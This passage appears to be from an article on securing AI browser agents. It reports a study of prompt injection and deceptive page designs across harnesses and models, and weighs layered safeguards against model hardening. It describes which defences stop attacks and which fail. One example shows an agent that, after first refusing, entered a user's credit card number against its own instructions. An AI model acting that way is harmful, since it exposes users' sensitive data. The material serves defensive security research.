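A model's success rate on its own doesn't carry over exactly to the product built on it. Wu and colleagues measured this by changing the harness, the software that gives a model its view of the page, organises its planning and turns its decisions into clicks.

They combined six open-source harnesses with seven models and ran 505 attack tasks. Of these, 158 involved prompt injection, 187 involved deceptive page designs and 160 involved harmful requests from the user. Each attack had a matching harmless task. If an agent resisted the attack but also failed the harmless task, the researchers excluded the result, because the agent might simply have been too clumsy to carry out the attack. The attack success rate was therefore:

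attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ (successful attacks + attacks resisted by an agent able to do the task)

Averaged across the models, prompt injection success ranged from 8.04% in the Skyvern 1.0 harness to 49.44% in SeeAct. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, Agent-E resisted 83.79% of all attacks and Skyvern 2.0 resisted 42.89%. The harness, the model and the combination of the two each had a statistically significant effect.

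In these harnesses, prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 36.03% of the counted tasks, although the model had the lowest rate, 0.5%, in the 2026 public competition. The two figures use different attacks and denominators, so the harness can't explain the whole difference. But the attack success rate that a model maker reports may be a poor guide to the security of an agent that someone else builds on the model.

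Some of the harm occurred without planted instructions. Wu and colleagues included pages with an unsuitable element, such as a credit card field in a course selection form, but no text urging the agent to use it. These pages often misled the agents as frequently as the explicit attacks did. SeeAct's injection rates were 50.00% without planted text and 49.37% with it. Training a model to ignore planted instructions doesn't address such cases, but a check that compares each action with the user's request might.

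The researchers also examined where successful defences took effect. For attacks from web pages, two features helped:

- **Filtering the page:** Agent-E passes on mainly the text and elements relevant to the task, and it stopped 78.99% of web attacks at this stage. Exposing every element lowered the rate from 56.94% to 50.70% in a test on 100 sampled tasks, a small drop that could be partly chance.
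- **Repeating the user's goal:** Skyvern 1.0 reminds its planner of the original request. Removing the reminder lowered the share of remaining attacks stopped at the planning stage from 70.73% to 54.05%.

Chrome's plan to hide unrelated frames resembles the filtering, and its critic is a separate check against the user's goal. Checks at the last stage, where the software turns a decision into a click, stopped less than 5% of the remaining web attacks in every harness. Wu and colleagues explain that each click or form entry looks harmless by itself, and they recommend checks at this stage only as a fallback.

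This result seriously challenges the idea that a check can detect the harm in an action. It doesn't settle whether Chrome's critic can do so, because none of the six harnesses had a dedicated safety check at that stage. Four used fixed rules that only translated decisions into browser commands and could not refuse a harmful one. Still, the result shows why the critic needs the user's request and a meaningful description of the action.

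In one case, Skyvern 1.0 was filling out a job application that asked for a credit card number at the end. It first refused to fill in the card field. But it didn't notice that the form had gone through, so it kept trying, and eventually treated the card number as necessary and entered it, even though its prompt still included the instruction not to provide sensitive information. Chrome's design can return control to the user after repeated failures, which would interrupt such a loop if the planner or critic recognised the attempts as failures.

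Wu and colleagues also tested Google's own tool, using Gemini 3.7 Flash. Prompt injection succeeded in 14.29% of the counted tasks and deceptive designs in 25.51%. The figures for Anthropic's computer-use tool, running the older and smaller Haiku 4.5, were 16.67% and 22.12%. Google hasn't provided an attack success rate for Gemini's computer use, so these results help fill that gap, but they are weak evidence about Chrome, which adds a critic and origin limits. The API's screenshot scan was also off if the researchers kept the default settings. The attacks came from earlier studies, and a determined attacker would adapt them.

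### Guarantees, repairs and costs

Training can't guarantee that a particular page is safe, but Chrome's fixed list of sensitive sites and its password manager offer narrow guarantees. The classifier, the critic and the gating function are models, so Google can offer only a success rate for them. CaMeL and SPIDES guarantee more, but only if someone writes the policies or labels the pages.

A guarantee also covers only the attack route its designers anticipated. ITPro's *Flaw in Chrome's Gemini Live gave attackers access to user cameras* describes a vulnerability outside all of these layers, CVE-2026-0628, which let a malicious browser extension take over Chrome's Gemini panel until Google fixed it in January 2026. Ordinary browser bugs can bypass the layers too. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* reports that Google patched 62 Chrome flaws found by an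 Anthropic model, including 13 that could let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. Neither report describes a prompt injection that got past the agent's safeguards. Roesner and Kohlbrenner didn't achieve one on auto browse either, though they tried only a simple attack.

Layered safeguards are easier to audit because each layer makes a separate decision that investigators can examine. After an off-task attack, an investigator with the right logs could see whether the classifier flagged the review, whether the gating function admitted the webmail and whether the critic approved the click. With only a hardened model, the investigator would have the page and the bad action but little evidence of why one led to the other. Parker says the origin limits can be "audited and reasoned about within the client", and anyone can read the related code in Chromium. Outsiders may be unable to inspect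 the critic in the same way.

Clear boundaries also make the reward programme more useful. Google already concedes that a model can be made to follow a planted instruction, but a researcher who gets the agent to type on an origin outside its list has demonstrated a definite fault.

Fixed rules are usually the quickest to repair. Google can add a site to the sensitive list without retraining anything, and Parker notes that Chrome's automatic updates deliver fixes to users very quickly. A small classifier can learn a new type of attack, although Liu and colleagues found that such training did not help against other types. Retraining the main model takes more work, and Google has to check that the change hasn't harmed the model's other abilities. But a better model helps every product that uses it, including agents whose developers added no safeguards.

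Hardening is faster than layered safeguards because a trained model needs no extra call before each click. If Chrome's critic took, say, one second to check each action, a task with 30 actions would take 30 seconds longer. A confirmation delays the task until the user notices it, which could take hours if the task is running in the background.

The effect on task completion varies more widely. Chen and colleagues' text detector and CaMeL each lowered it by about seven percentage points, while SPIDES did not lower it with one model. Hardening can also lower task completion if the model starts mistaking a shop's legitimate instructions for attacks and refusing them.

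Restricting the agent can also lower the risk. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 128 papers, describes a general trade-off between flexibility and security. An agent that follows a fixed sequence of steps on a few known sites gives attackers fewer openings, but it couldn't buy a shirt from a shop its developer didn't know about. Chrome's agent is at the flexible end because it reads arbitrary pages, uses the user's own accounts and decides its next step as it goes.

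A low attack success rate is hard to judge without the matching number of completed tasks, because an agent that stopped at every page would have a rate of zero. Anthropic's browser results don't include the share of ordinary tasks that auto mode blocked or interrupted.
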